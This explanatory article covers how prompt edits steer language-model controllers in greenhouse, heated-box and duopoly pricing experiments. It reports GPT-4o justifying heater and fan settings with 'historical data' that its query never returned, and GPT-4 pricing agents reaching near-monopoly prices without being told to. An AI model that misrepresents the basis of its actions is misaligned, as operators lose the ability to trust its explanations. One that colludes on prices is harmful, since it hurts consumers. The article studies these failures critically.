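# Steering language models by editing their prompts in real-time control loops, and where this control fails

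## How a prompt steers a model inside a control loop

A control loop is a repeated cycle of observing a system, choosing an action, applying it and observing the result. For example, a household thermostat reads the room temperature, compares it with a target called the setpoint, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. Whatever chooses the action is called the controller. Most controllers are mechanical devices or short formulas, and engineers change their behaviour by replacing a part or changing a number.

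A language model can take the controller's place. It is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of a word. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. In the loop, a second program writes the sensor readings into the prompt and turns the model's answer into commands for the equipment. The operator can then try to change what the equipment does by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

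Prompts appeal to engineers because they take almost no effort to write, though their effect is harder to establish. With a conventional controller, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Control*, even a fairly simple process needs someone to choose a mathematical model of it, encode the objectives, tune the controller's parameters and test the result. That work usually starts again when the machine ages or engineers install a new sensor or set a new objective.

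### One turn of the loop

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) describes a small control loop. The system is a 50 by 50 by 60 centimetre box with a heater, whose power can be set from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and a fan that is either on or off. Each action lasts 60 seconds.

At the start of each turn, a program reads the temperatures inside the box and in the surrounding room, and writes both into a message along with the setpoint. The program usually does this with a template, a fixed paragraph with gaps in it. Rasheed and colleagues print one for a greenhouse of the same size. It contains a question about what the heater and fan values should be to maintain a certain temperature, along with the current readings, and has placeholders that the program fills with numbers at every step. The model therefore receives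 a reading of 25 °C as a few characters in a sentence.

At every call, the program also sends the same system prompt, which the developer or operator writes. In the box experiment, this prompt states that the model controls an enclosure, gives the goal and the permitted heater and fan values, explains that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it, and specifies the answer format. The program must resend the prompt because the model retains nothing between calls.

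The model then writes its answer. Østensen and colleagues ask for it in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields that software can read. One field holds a short explanation and another holds the heater and fan values.

A parser, which is an ordinary program, extracts the values and checks them. If the plan is invalid (for example, a heater value of 1.4), the parser reports the error to the model and requests another plan. This check covers only the plan's form, so it would accept full heating on a hot afternoon. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such systems, therefore adds a safety filter in front of the equipment. The filter compares each command with a set of states that engineers have declared safe, and makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system inside that set.

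The last part is the actuator, which acts on the world. The heater runs at the chosen fraction for a minute, the temperature changes, and the program takes a new reading.

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, compress all this into three functions. If s is the state of the system at time t and q is the prompt, then

q(t) = P(s(t), q(t−1)),  Y = F(q(t)),  a(t) = φ(Y).

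P builds the prompt from the current state and the earlier prompt. The model F turns the prompt into a string of tokens Y, and φ turns the tokens into an action. Editing the instructions changes the text that P assembles, retraining the model changes F, and replacing the parser changes φ.

### Why one sentence can change the next action

A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer Y with tokens y₁, y₂, … is the product of these steps:

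p(Y | q) = p(y₁ | q) × p(y₂ | q, y₁) × p(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

The prompt q appears in every factor, so changing one sentence in it can alter the probability of every token in the answer without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Because the program sends the system prompt again with each call, the edit takes effect at the next action. It may have no visible effect, however, if it shifts the probabilities only a little and the most likely answer stays the same.

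Setting a task through a prompt became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a written instruction, sometimes with a few examples, without updating its weights. The standard method until then was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task.

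The two methods are closer relatives than that history suggests. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a model of the common transformer design is exactly the effect of a particular change to its weights. The core of the proof is short. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and that its input is the vector z without the prompt and z_C with it. Now add to W the patch

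ΔW = W (z_C − z) zᵀ / ‖z‖².

Multiplying the patched matrix by z gives W z_C, so the patched layer produces the same output without the prompt as the original layer does with it. A second patch, to a vector that scales the layer's output, does the same for the rest of the block. The same argument then applies to each layer of the network in turn.

A prompt edit therefore amounts to a temporary weight change. The change depends on the current token and must be recalculated for the next one. Fine-tuning makes a single change that applies to all later inputs, whereas a sentence in the prompt stops having an effect once someone deletes it. The theorem also doesn't identify which sentence would produce the weight change that makes the heater behave as desired, which is what matters most to an operator.

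### A sentence compared with a gain

The most common industrial controller, the proportional–integral–derivative or PID controller, computes its command from the error e, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt.

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the errors accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The three constants are called gains. Doubling K_p doubles the first term whatever the error is, and with a reasonable model of the equipment, an engineer can calculate the consequences before switching it on.

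The system prompt of Østensen and colleagues contains an instruction similar in function to the gain K_p. The prompt defines the error and tells the model to "use smaller control values when |e| is small", but it doesn't specify how much smaller the values should be or how small the error must be. The model fills in these numbers at each call, and they may vary between calls because identical prompts can produce different outputs.

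Du and Chan try to analyse this looseness with ordinary control theory. In the design they favour, the model supplies settings θ to a conventional controller, and each setting is written as an ideal value plus an error, θ = θ* + δ. If large errors are improbable enough, and if the controller responds smoothly to its settings, then the model's mistakes act like a bounded disturbance, which engineers know how to handle. Du and Chan call the result a design template, not a theorem. It depends heavily on large errors being improbable, and a prompt comes with no estimate of how often they will occur.

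Language models lack a property called Lipschitz continuity, on which much of the analysis of learned controllers relies. A function has this property when the change in its output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Raising a heater controller's gain from 10 to 10.1 changes its command only slightly, but replacing a word in a prompt with a near-synonym may change the model's output a lot.

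A prompt can include instructions that a PID controller's formula has no term for. To keep a fan off after ten at night, the owner of a PID controller would need a programmer to add that rule. With a language model, the prompt needs only the sentence "Keep the fan off after ten at night" and the current time.

Changing a model's behaviour by retraining takes more work than editing its prompt. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026) train a small model to translate managers' written instructions into settings for a system that distributes computing work. Finding the right answer for each training example requires a search with one to two thousand simulated evaluations, though a shared cache supplies most of them. They also have to guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills while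 learning new ones. Editing a prompt cannot cause this loss because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still disrupt how the model follows other sentences in the prompt.

### Goal, priority and manner

Prompt edits differ in what they change, and the box experiment includes an example of each kind. The *goal* is the state the model should bring about, which in this experiment is a temperature at the setpoint. Replacing 28 °C with 24 °C in the prompt changes the goal, exactly as turning the dial on a thermostat does.

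The *priority* specifies which goal comes first when two conflict. Østensen and colleagues give two versions of their system prompt that differ in one sentence. In the second version, accurate temperature is the second priority and "the first priority is to have a minimal usage of the" heater or the fan, depending on the trial.

A classical controller would represent this trade-off with two numerical weights. In model predictive control, a program compares possible sequences of actions by a penalty, typically the squared distance from the target times one weight plus the squared effort times another. An engineer who wants less effort raises the second weight, and the ratio of the weights sets how much inaccuracy to accept for each unit of effort saved. The priority sentence ranks the two goals but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Taken literally, it is even absurd,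 because the least possible use of a heater is to leave it off, and the box would then not stay above room temperature. To control the box at all, the model has to choose its own compromise, and two models may reasonably choose different ones.

Li and colleagues avoid part of this ambiguity by sorting instructions into soft clauses, which express a preference and set a weight, and hard clauses, which set a limit. Their example of a hard clause is "at most 64 MB may cross into the cloud during the run". A numerical limit leaves far less to interpretation, and a program can check whether the system kept to it.

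The *manner* is how the model carries out the task when the goal and priorities are fixed. The line about smaller control values and the request to explain each decision briefly are both instructions about manner. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish settings that define what a manager wants from settings that govern how the controller achieves it. In their system, a fixed rule derives the first group from the stated instruction, because a model that chose those settings would be choosing the objective it is scored against. An ordinary prompt mixes goal, priorities and manner in one block of text, and an instruction about manner, such as a request for gentle heating, can end up acting as a priority on saving energy.

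### When the world does not wait

So far we have assumed that the model's answer arrives in time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the loop that differ on this point. In the synchronous loop, the program sends the current state to the model and waits as long as the model takes to answer. The environment doesn't change until the program applies the action. Chess without a clock works like this, and so does most software that edits files.

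In the real-time loop, the world updates at its own interval. The program sends the model the state and waits one interval. If an action is ready, the program applies it. Otherwise, it applies a null action and the world updates anyway.

Which loop applies depends on both the model and the setting. Schneider and colleagues note that the real-time loop becomes synchronous again if the interval between steps is long enough. A delay of three seconds per answer matters little in a greenhouse with one-minute steps, but in a game that updates ten times a second, the model misses about thirty updates per answer. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a collection of test environments, can run either loop or something in between, because its clock can run at a chosen fraction of normal speed or stop until the model acts.

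When the model has not finished its answer by the end of a step, the surrounding program has to supply an action. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this the default action in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. In two of their three games the player's figure keeps moving in the same direction, and in the third it stands idle. Du and Chan treat a call that times out like a lost message in a network, so the previous setting stays in force. Either choice can cause harm in some systems. For example, a heater that holds its last setting may be holding full power. Editing the prompt cannot change the default, because the program supplies it, so an instruction to brake for pedestrians has no effect during a step in which the model has not finished its answer.

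A late answer also produces an action that fits a situation that has passed, which Schneider and colleagues call the stale state problem. The test suite *Realtime-Bench* (2026) simulates this delay. It divides the number of output tokens by a fixed token rate to get the time elapsed since the observation, then advances the environment by that amount before applying the action. The model never sees the observations due in between. Wen and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues also measure time in tokens, which keeps the results independent of the hardware.

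### How long an answer takes

Latency is the time between an observation and the action chosen in response to it. For a language model most of it follows a simple rule, which Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its hosted models, gives as the time to the first token plus the time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens generated. Put in terms of speed:

latency = fixed overhead + output tokens ÷ tokens per second.

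With an overhead of 0.4 seconds and a speed of 100 tokens per second, a bare command of 20 tokens takes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 seconds. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. If it produces 2,000 tokens, the response takes 0.4 + 20 = 20.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, so it travels about 8 metres during the short response and about 283 metres during the long one.

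These round numbers may understate the delay. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) timed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a fixed delay of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds per call plus about 19 milliseconds per output token, or about 52 tokens per second. At those rates, the 20-token command takes between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds. The 2,000-token answer takes about 40 seconds if the rule holds that far beyond the typical answers in the data, which were around 100 tokens long. Faster models and hardware reduce these constants, but generation time still grows in proportion to the answer's length.

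The length of the prompt has little effect on latency. Sreenivasa found no added wait for longer inputs between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, and attributes this to the model reading the whole prompt in one parallel pass but writing its answer one token at a time. OpenAI's developer guide, *Latency optimization*, estimates that halving the output may cut latency by about half, while halving the prompt may save only 1 to 5 per cent. The guide also advises placing the changing parts of a prompt late, so that the provider can reuse its processing of the unchanged beginning. In a control loop, standing instructions would therefore go first and sensor readings last.

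An extra sentence of instruction therefore adds almost no delay unless it makes the model write more, as the request for a brief explanation does. In the answer format of Østensen and colleagues, the explanation comes before the heater and fan values, so it delays them. At 100 tokens per second, a 60-token explanation would double the 0.6 seconds that the command takes alone. Capping the answer's length is a crude remedy because, as Microsoft warns, the cap can cut the response short. A parser will reject an incomplete JSON object, and each rejection then requires another full call.

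Li and colleagues conclude that a model in the feedback loop limits how quickly the whole system can react. Their design takes the model out of the fast loop. The model runs once per instruction, or when someone declares that circumstances have changed, and a validator checks the settings it proposes. A conventional controller then acts every second under those settings without calling the model. Du and Chan recommend the same division of labour for safety, because engineers can give only weaker guarantees when the model is more closely tied to the fast loop. Editing the instruction still changes behaviour in such a system, but only through the settings that the controller has.

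### What to ask of a prompt edit

Before relying on an edited prompt, an operator needs to know whether the edit changed the model's behaviour as intended. Steerability is how far changing an instruction produces the intended change in behaviour in the same situation. A heater also runs less when the weather turns warm, so an operator can attribute an energy saving to the edited prompt only by comparing results under equal conditions.

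One successful run is weak evidence that a prompt edit steers the system reliably, because the system can respond to the same prompt in different ways. Repeated runs show how much behaviour varies when nothing has changed. Rewording the instruction without altering its meaning shows the system's paraphrase sensitivity, which is how much its behaviour depends on phrasing. If such a rewording affects the heater as much as the priority sentence did, the operator has not found a usable control.

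A long chain of thought makes each decision slower and, because providers bill by the token, more expensive. How much the delay matters depends on the loop. Twenty seconds of reasoning would be dangerously long for a car in traffic, but a greenhouse controller with one-minute steps could take that long at every step.

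## A greenhouse heater and fan: one sentence changes the priorities

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-4o control the heater and fan of a miniature greenhouse. They then changed one sentence of its prompt so that sparing the fan took priority over getting the temperature right.

### The greenhouse and its controllers

The greenhouse is an acrylic box that holds a living plant, a 100-watt ceramic heater and fans that move up to 68 cubic metres of air per hour. At that rate the fans could replace all the air in the box in about eight seconds. GPT-4o had to make the inside temperature follow a target, called the reference, that rose and fell during the run.

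In the simplest variant, GPT-4o receives only the prompt and answers in a single call. A second variant can query a database of past runs to see which heater and fan settings went with which temperatures. In the remaining variants, GPT-4o proposes several settings, a predictive model estimates the temperature each would produce, and GPT-4o picks one. Rasheed and colleagues built three such predictors from 15 recordings that averaged 212 minutes each:

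- a linear formula over recent readings and settings
- an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory of earlier readings
- a hybrid, in which a neural network corrects a physical equation for heat flow

### The two prompts

Both prompts use the greenhouse template described above and name the tool to use, if there is one. The first prompt adds: "It is important that the temperature in the greenhouse matches the target temperature exactly." The second replaces this with the priority sentence that Østensen and colleagues later reused almost word for word. Here, the sentence puts minimal fan use first and accurate temperature second.

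This edit both drops the demand for exactness and adds a preference about the fan. A model might run the fan less just because it no longer has to correct every small error. A third prompt with neither sentence would have separated the two effects, but Rasheed and colleagues did not include one.

### What happened to the fan and the temperature

With the accuracy prompt, every variant followed the reference, but they used the heater and fan differently. The prompt-only variant used the fan sparingly and kept to a few heater levels. The database variant mostly ran the heater close to fully on or fully off. The variants with predictors used more heater levels, and some kept oscillating after reaching the target.

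With the fan prompt, fan use fell in all five variants, modestly in the prompt-only and database variants and more in the three with predictors. The size of the drop is a poor measure of how well each variant followed the instruction, because a controller that already rarely runs the fan can't reduce its use by much.

The database variant may have used the fan sparingly for another reason. In their worked examples, Rasheed and colleagues direct GPT-4o to a conventional controller's log, which is titled as a run with a penalty on control effort. One of those examples has no fan instruction in its prompt. If the main runs used the same log, GPT-4o was imitating a controller that already limited its fan use, whether or not the prompt asked for that.

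The saving had a cost in accuracy for the variants with predictors, which tracked the reference worse when it fell. The physical equation for the box explains why:

dT/dt = H / (ρVC_p) − F(T − T_amb) / V.

Here T is the inside temperature, T_amb the outside temperature, H the heating power, F the fan's airflow, V the volume of the box, ρ the density of air and C_p its heat capacity. Only the second term can lower the temperature, and it is zero when the fan is off, so in this idealised equation the box cannot cool without the fan running. The real box does lose heat through its walls, but slowly. In one example, the box starts at 27 °C with the outside at 23 °C, and the LSTM predicts 26.8 °C at the end of its forecast with the heater and fan both off.

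Sparing the fan has almost no downside while the target temperature is rising, because the heater provides the warming. But the fan is the only strong means of cooling, and the prompt discourages its use even when the target falls. A trial with a steadily rising target would have hidden this drawback of the new sentence.

The error rankings are less clear-cut. Rasheed and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the actual temperature and the target. It was lowest for the database and LSTM variants with the accuracy prompt. The prompt-only variant with the *fan* prompt was close behind, ahead of the linear and hybrid variants. Less fan use may have made the temperature steadier, because the fan and heater work against each other, but the difference may also be noise. In a companion paper on the same greenhouse, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning,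 and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) put the sensor's uncertainty at ±0.5 °C and conclude that they can hardly call any one controller superior.

I would trust the direction of the fan result more than its size.

If fan use had been equally likely to rise or fall in each variant, all five would have moved in the intended direction only once in 32 trials. But the five share one model and one box, and Rasheed and colleagues don't describe rerunning the same prompt or rewording it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to the sentence.

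### A weight that no one wrote down

A control engineer would express the same preference as an objective to minimise:

J = Σ (T_ref − T)² + w Σ u_f.

Model predictive control minimises this kind of penalty, summed minute by minute. T_ref is the target temperature, u_f is 1 for each minute the fan runs and 0 otherwise, and w is the squared error worth accepting to save one minute of fan use.

The accuracy prompt corresponds roughly to w = 0, while the fan prompt, read literally, makes w infinite. GPT-4o behaved as if w were somewhere in between, since it used the fan less but didn't stop using it. The sentence therefore implies some finite weight, but nobody chose that weight and it isn't specified anywhere in the system.

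In model predictive control, the weight is explicit. In the penalised version, Rasheed and colleagues set a weight of 10 on squared temperature error and 1 each on squared fan and heater use. Dividing by ten gives w = 0.1 for the fan, so a minute of fan use adds as much to the controller's objective as a minute spent √0.1 ≈ 0.32 °C from the target. Doubling w raises that figure to 0.45 °C. In their trial, the penalised controller heated too little to keep up with the reference, and an engineer would know to try lowering the heater's weight. With a language model, no wording of the prompt is known to double or halve w.

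The companion paper also includes a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. Its reward included the preference, and training then took 100,000 simulated steps. Stating the preference in a sentence of the prompt was much less work, but it left unknown how much weight the language model gave that preference.

The weight can't always be worked out from the model's choices. In one example from *Large Language Models for Control*, the box is at 27 °C, the target is 30 °C, and the prompt is slightly softer, asking for minimal fan use "when possible". With the fan off, the LSTM predicts 30.08 °C with the heater at full power and 28.93 °C with it at 0.8. Neither plan uses the fan, so full power gives the lower J whatever w is. GPT-4o still chose 0.8, on the grounds that full power could overshoot and require cooling at the next step.

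GPT-4o's choice added 1.07² − 0.08² ≈ 1.14 of squared error and avoided perhaps one minute of fan use. Taken at face value, that would put w at 1.14 or more, at least eleven times the engineer's value. However, the summary that Rasheed and colleagues print wrongly lists 0.8 as the setting that came closest to 30 °C. The record doesn't show whether the choice reflects a heavy penalty on fan use or an arithmetic error.

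### The same sentence in five models

Østensen and colleagues tried the priority sentence on five models, and also gave them identical readings under each prompt. The table lists the heater settings the models chose when the box was at 25 °C, the target was 30 °C and the surroundings were at 20 °C. The fan was off unless marked.

| Model | No priority sentence | Minimal fan use first | Minimal heater use first |
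|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.00, fan on | 0.00, fan on | 1.00, fan on |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10, fan on |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The box needs heat in this situation, and four of the models already had the fan off, so a sentence about the fan should not have changed their settings. But two of them, Qwen-3 and GPT-4o, cut the heater from 0.80 to 0.50, and Qwen-3's explanation mentions avoiding "excessive energy use", which the prompt did not ask for. The instruction about one device seems to have acted as a general instruction to save energy. The same thing may have happened in the greenhouse, where average heater use also fell in several variants with the fan prompt.

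Given the same readings and the same prompt with the heater sentence, Qwen-3 set the heater to 0.20 and GPT-4o set it to 0.50, two and a half times as much heat. Each model answered only once, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between calls. Both kept their average error below 0.2 °C over a run of about six hours, so neither compromise was unreasonable. But an operator who swapped one model for the other could change the controller's priorities without editing the prompt.

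With the heater sentence, Mistral almost stopped heating and relied on the fan to regulate the temperature, and its average error rose from under 1 °C to 6.5 °C. Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini used more heat over the full run than they had before the instruction to use less. Qwen-3 performed best, with average errors of 0.086 °C without a priority sentence, 0.098 °C with the heater sentence and 0.104 °C with the fan sentence.

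The models also differed in how they cooled the box. With the box at 25 °C and both the target and the surroundings at 20 °C, Qwen-3 would still run the fan when the prompt included the fan sentence, while GPT-4o kept it off and let the box cool by itself. Over the full run, GPT-4o was slow to bring the temperature down after each peak, much like the predictor variants in the greenhouse.

The language model can instead output the weights. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a language model to turn a passenger's remark, such as "I am feeling dizzy", into settings for a simulated car's controller. The model rates six terms of the controller's objective, including speed tracking and smooth steering, from 1 to 10. A program divides each rating by the average of the six and multiplies the result by an expert's nominal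 weight for that term. If all six ratings are 5 and one rises to 10, that term's weight rises to 71 per cent above nominal and the others fall to 14 per cent below.

The passenger approves a plain-language description before the new weights take effect. The model cannot alter a separate, very large penalty on likely collisions. It may still misjudge what a dizzy passenger wants, but an engineer can read the resulting weights and correct them.

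### Citing data that never arrived

In one failed example, Rasheed and colleagues asked GPT-4o to bring the greenhouse from 28.4 °C to 31 °C, using a past run as a guide. The first database query returned the start and end times of that run. The second query, which should have fetched the temperatures and settings, never ran. GPT-4o still set the heater to 0.75 and turned the fan on, citing "historical data" in its explanation.

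The fan setting was counterproductive because it would draw in air at 22.6 °C while the box needed warming. Both values were within the permitted range, so a parser would have accepted them. The explanation sounded well founded, and only comparing it with the query log revealed the problem. Rasheed and colleagues suggest having the surrounding program block any action unless the database has returned at least one row.

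That rule may not be enough. Østensen and colleagues print an exchange in which a model consults a run with exactly the same start and end times. The model reports that the heater stayed off and the fan stayed on throughout, but the sample rows in *Large Language Models for Control* show the heater between 0.42 and full power and the fan off, so at least one account is wrong. The model then recommends running the heater at half power with the fan on, while conceding that the fan would offset the heating.

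### Against conventional controllers

In the companion paper, model predictive control had the lowest tracking error of the three kinds of controller. With no penalty on control effort, the best GPT-4o variant behaved much like model predictive control but used the heater and fan more. Tracking error varied widely among the GPT-4o variants, depending on their tools and prompts. Rasheed and colleagues found that with the penalty, GPT-4o used the equipment considerably less without tracking much worse.

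*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) compared language models with a PID controller on two small laboratory heaters. The task was to hold the heaters' average temperature at a target while a fan constantly cooled one of them. One model call proposed the power for both heaters, and further calls checked the proposal and sent it back for revision if they rejected it.

On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had a time-weighted average error of 1.03, against 0.76 for PID. In simulation the errors were 0.62 and 0.21, so GPT-3.5's was about three times as large. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 in the simulation, at 0.82, and two small Llama models had errors of about 1.9 and 2.1. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to PID, which is generous given these numbers.

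Some of the errors came from poor physics. A model left out heat losses in one calculation, and a series of forecasts was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

Delay was also a problem. Each command was meant to run for 30 seconds, but on the real heaters a decision took 34.2 seconds on average and 72.7 at worst. The heaters kept running on the old command until the new one arrived, so the readings no longer matched the model's predictions. Vyas and Mercangöz found that this mismatch led to more rejected proposals, which made the delay longer. In the simulation, which they paused while the model computed each decision, the average was 12.5 seconds. A greenhouse with one-minute steps could accommodate the average delay on the real heaters, but not the longest.

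Vyas and Mercangöz also prompted the model to minimise power, so part of its extra error could come from saving power. They never removed or reworded that instruction, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much it mattered.

There are still few trials in real buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, finds that studies of occupants' comfort are mostly about advice, feedback and models of behaviour. Its strongest evidence of actual control in a building comes from one line of office experiments.

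## Pricing and trading agents: small wording changes with large effects

Rasheed and colleagues edited a sentence that mentioned the greenhouse fan, and fan use fell, so an operator could have guessed the direction of the change. Such guesses are harder in markets, because each seller's best price depends on what the others charge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of pricing agents to maximise long-run profit and varied a few lines about how to search for a good price. Prices changed considerably, although none of those lines set a price level. An August 2026 revision of the paper adds newer tests.

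### Two sellers and a demand formula

The agents play what economists call a repeated Bertrand duopoly. Two firms sell similar products for 300 periods. In each period both set a price without knowing the other's choice, and then see both prices along with their own sales and profit. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and x₂ = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25).

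The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. In some runs, Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. The figures below have that scaling removed.

When both firms charge 1.47, the competitive price, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. Each then makes a profit of 22.29 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, the monopoly price, and earn 33.75 from each.

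Two separate firms have a reason not to stay at 1.92. If one of them cuts its price to 1.66, the formula gives it a profit of about 41 and leaves its rival with about 20. High prices can still last in a repeated game if each firm expects a cut to provoke retaliation. Suppose the rival would respond by charging the competitive price forever, and that a firm values next period's profit at a fraction δ of this period's. Keeping the price high is then worthwhile if

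33.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22.29 δ / (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is above about 0.39. Even a fairly impatient seller can therefore have reason to keep prices high, without ever contacting its competitor. When pricing software reaches such an outcome although nobody designed it to, economists speak of autonomous algorithmic collusion.

Fish and colleagues borrowed the game from earlier work on Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that needs a long and costly training period before it prices well, whereas a language model is already trained. For the main experiment, they used OpenAI's GPT-4, the only one of five models that found the best price in all three trial runs as a lone seller.

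In each period, a program sends the model its instructions, the unit cost, the results of the last 100 periods, and two text files that the model wrote one period earlier, one for plans and one for insights. When Fish and colleagues emptied both files between periods in the lone-seller version, only 6 of 12 runs settled on the best price, compared with 12 of 12 when the files were kept. The instructions don't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor is also a program.

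### Two endings to one paragraph

Both versions of the instructions make long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One version, the profit prompt, then repeats this aim and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting prompt, permits risky or aggressive experiments, adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and advises against settling on a strategy too early. The prompts differ only in how they tell the agent to search for a strategy.

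Both firms used the same prompt in each run, with 21 runs per prompt. Over the last 50 periods, the undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit of 28.62 per firm, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, which exceeded the monopoly price in some runs, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. If the two prompts had the same effect, a price gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100,000 experiments. The evidence for the profit gap is weaker, because a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 20.

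The undercutting prompt seems to have worked by drawing the model's attention to a fact about demand it had already learned, rather than by supplying new information. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and all 20 agents with each prompt answered yes.

It is less clear which words made the difference, because the prompts differ in the reminder about profitability, the permission to take risks, the remark about undercutting and the advice on when to settle. Fish and colleagues did not test any of these changes separately, and the greenhouse experiment had the same weakness.

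The effect also depends on the rival's instructions. An agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than a rival with the undercutting prompt, and it charged less than it would have against a copy of itself. A seller who tests a prompt only against copies of the same agent could therefore badly overestimate the profit it will bring.

Economic theory predicts that impatient firms collude less, as the inequality above shows, so Fish and colleagues edited the undercutting prompt to state that profit received sooner "is always preferred to profit received later". The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, but the plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model focus on it more.

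The new sentence states a preference for earlier profit but not how strong it is, which makes the unchanged price less surprising. A seller with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 also prefers earlier profit but still has good reason to keep prices high. Replacing the sentence with a numerical discount factor would have made the prediction testable.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt another 21 times with GPT-5.2, a far more capable reasoning model released two years after the original experiment. It still charged well above the competitive price, with an average price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72, and its average profit was 27.19. The rerun left out the undercutting prompt, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two wordings persists in newer models. With the profit prompt, GPT-5.2 earned about as much as GPT-4 had with the *undercutting* prompt, so here too,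 changing the model may matter as much as changing the instructions.

### Replacing the agent's written plans

The profit prompt may have led to higher prices because it made the agents more likely to try to avoid price wars. The plans files contain 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mention a price war. Fish and colleagues compared the meaning of these 239 with reference phrases about avoiding or starting a price war, and classed 221 as about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of those 221 came from runs with the profit prompt.

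A correlation of this kind doesn't show that the plans affect the price. A model may write a plausible plan and then choose its price for unrelated reasons. Fish and colleagues therefore developed a test that they call implantation, which works as follows:

1. Choose a sentence from a real plan, such as one beginning "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
2. Return a finished run to its state just before one of periods 2 to 13, with the same history of prices and sales.
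3. Replace the agent's plans with the chosen sentence, and empty its insights file in case the contents contradict the new plan.
4. Let the model set a price, and compare it with the price it set at that point in the original run.

Testing three implanted sentences on two agents over 12 periods in each of 42 runs gave 3,024 comparisons. These sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average. Four sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038 in another 4,032 comparisons. If the change had come only from emptying the insights file, both sets would have moved the price in the same direction.

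A sentence had less effect when the original instructions already pushed the model in the same direction. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.025 with the undercutting prompt and by 0.050 with the profit prompt.

I think this is good evidence that the written plans influence the price, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two prompts they explain. The measured changes are small compared with the difference between 1.47 and 1.92. However, each trial measures only one decision early in a run, whereas the operator's single edit to the instructions acts on all 300 decisions, and the plan the model writes each period becomes part of its next prompt.

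Explicit worries about price wars are also rare, appearing in about one sentence in 400, so Fish and colleagues sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Plans from the undercutting prompt were more often about undercutting and exploration, while those from the profit prompt were more often about keeping prices steady and reacting to the competitor.

### How the agents reacted to a price cut

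High prices last in theory because firms punish cuts. To see whether the agents did this, Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depended on the two prices of the period before:

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × competitor's last price.

A positive b means that an agent cuts its price after its competitor does and raises it after its competitor does, which amounts to punishing cuts and rewarding increases. A larger a makes the reaction last longer. The estimates were a = 0.484 and b = 0.103 with the profit prompt, and a = 0.280 and b = 0.022 with the undercutting prompt. The b estimate for the undercutting prompt is hard to distinguish from zero.

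If a competitor lowers its price by 0.10 and keeps it there, an agent with the profit prompt lowers its own by about 0.01 in the next period. Part of each change carries over to the next period, so the agent's total reduction approaches b / (1 − a) ≈ 0.20 times the competitor's cut, or about 0.02. With the undercutting prompt, the total is only about 0.003.

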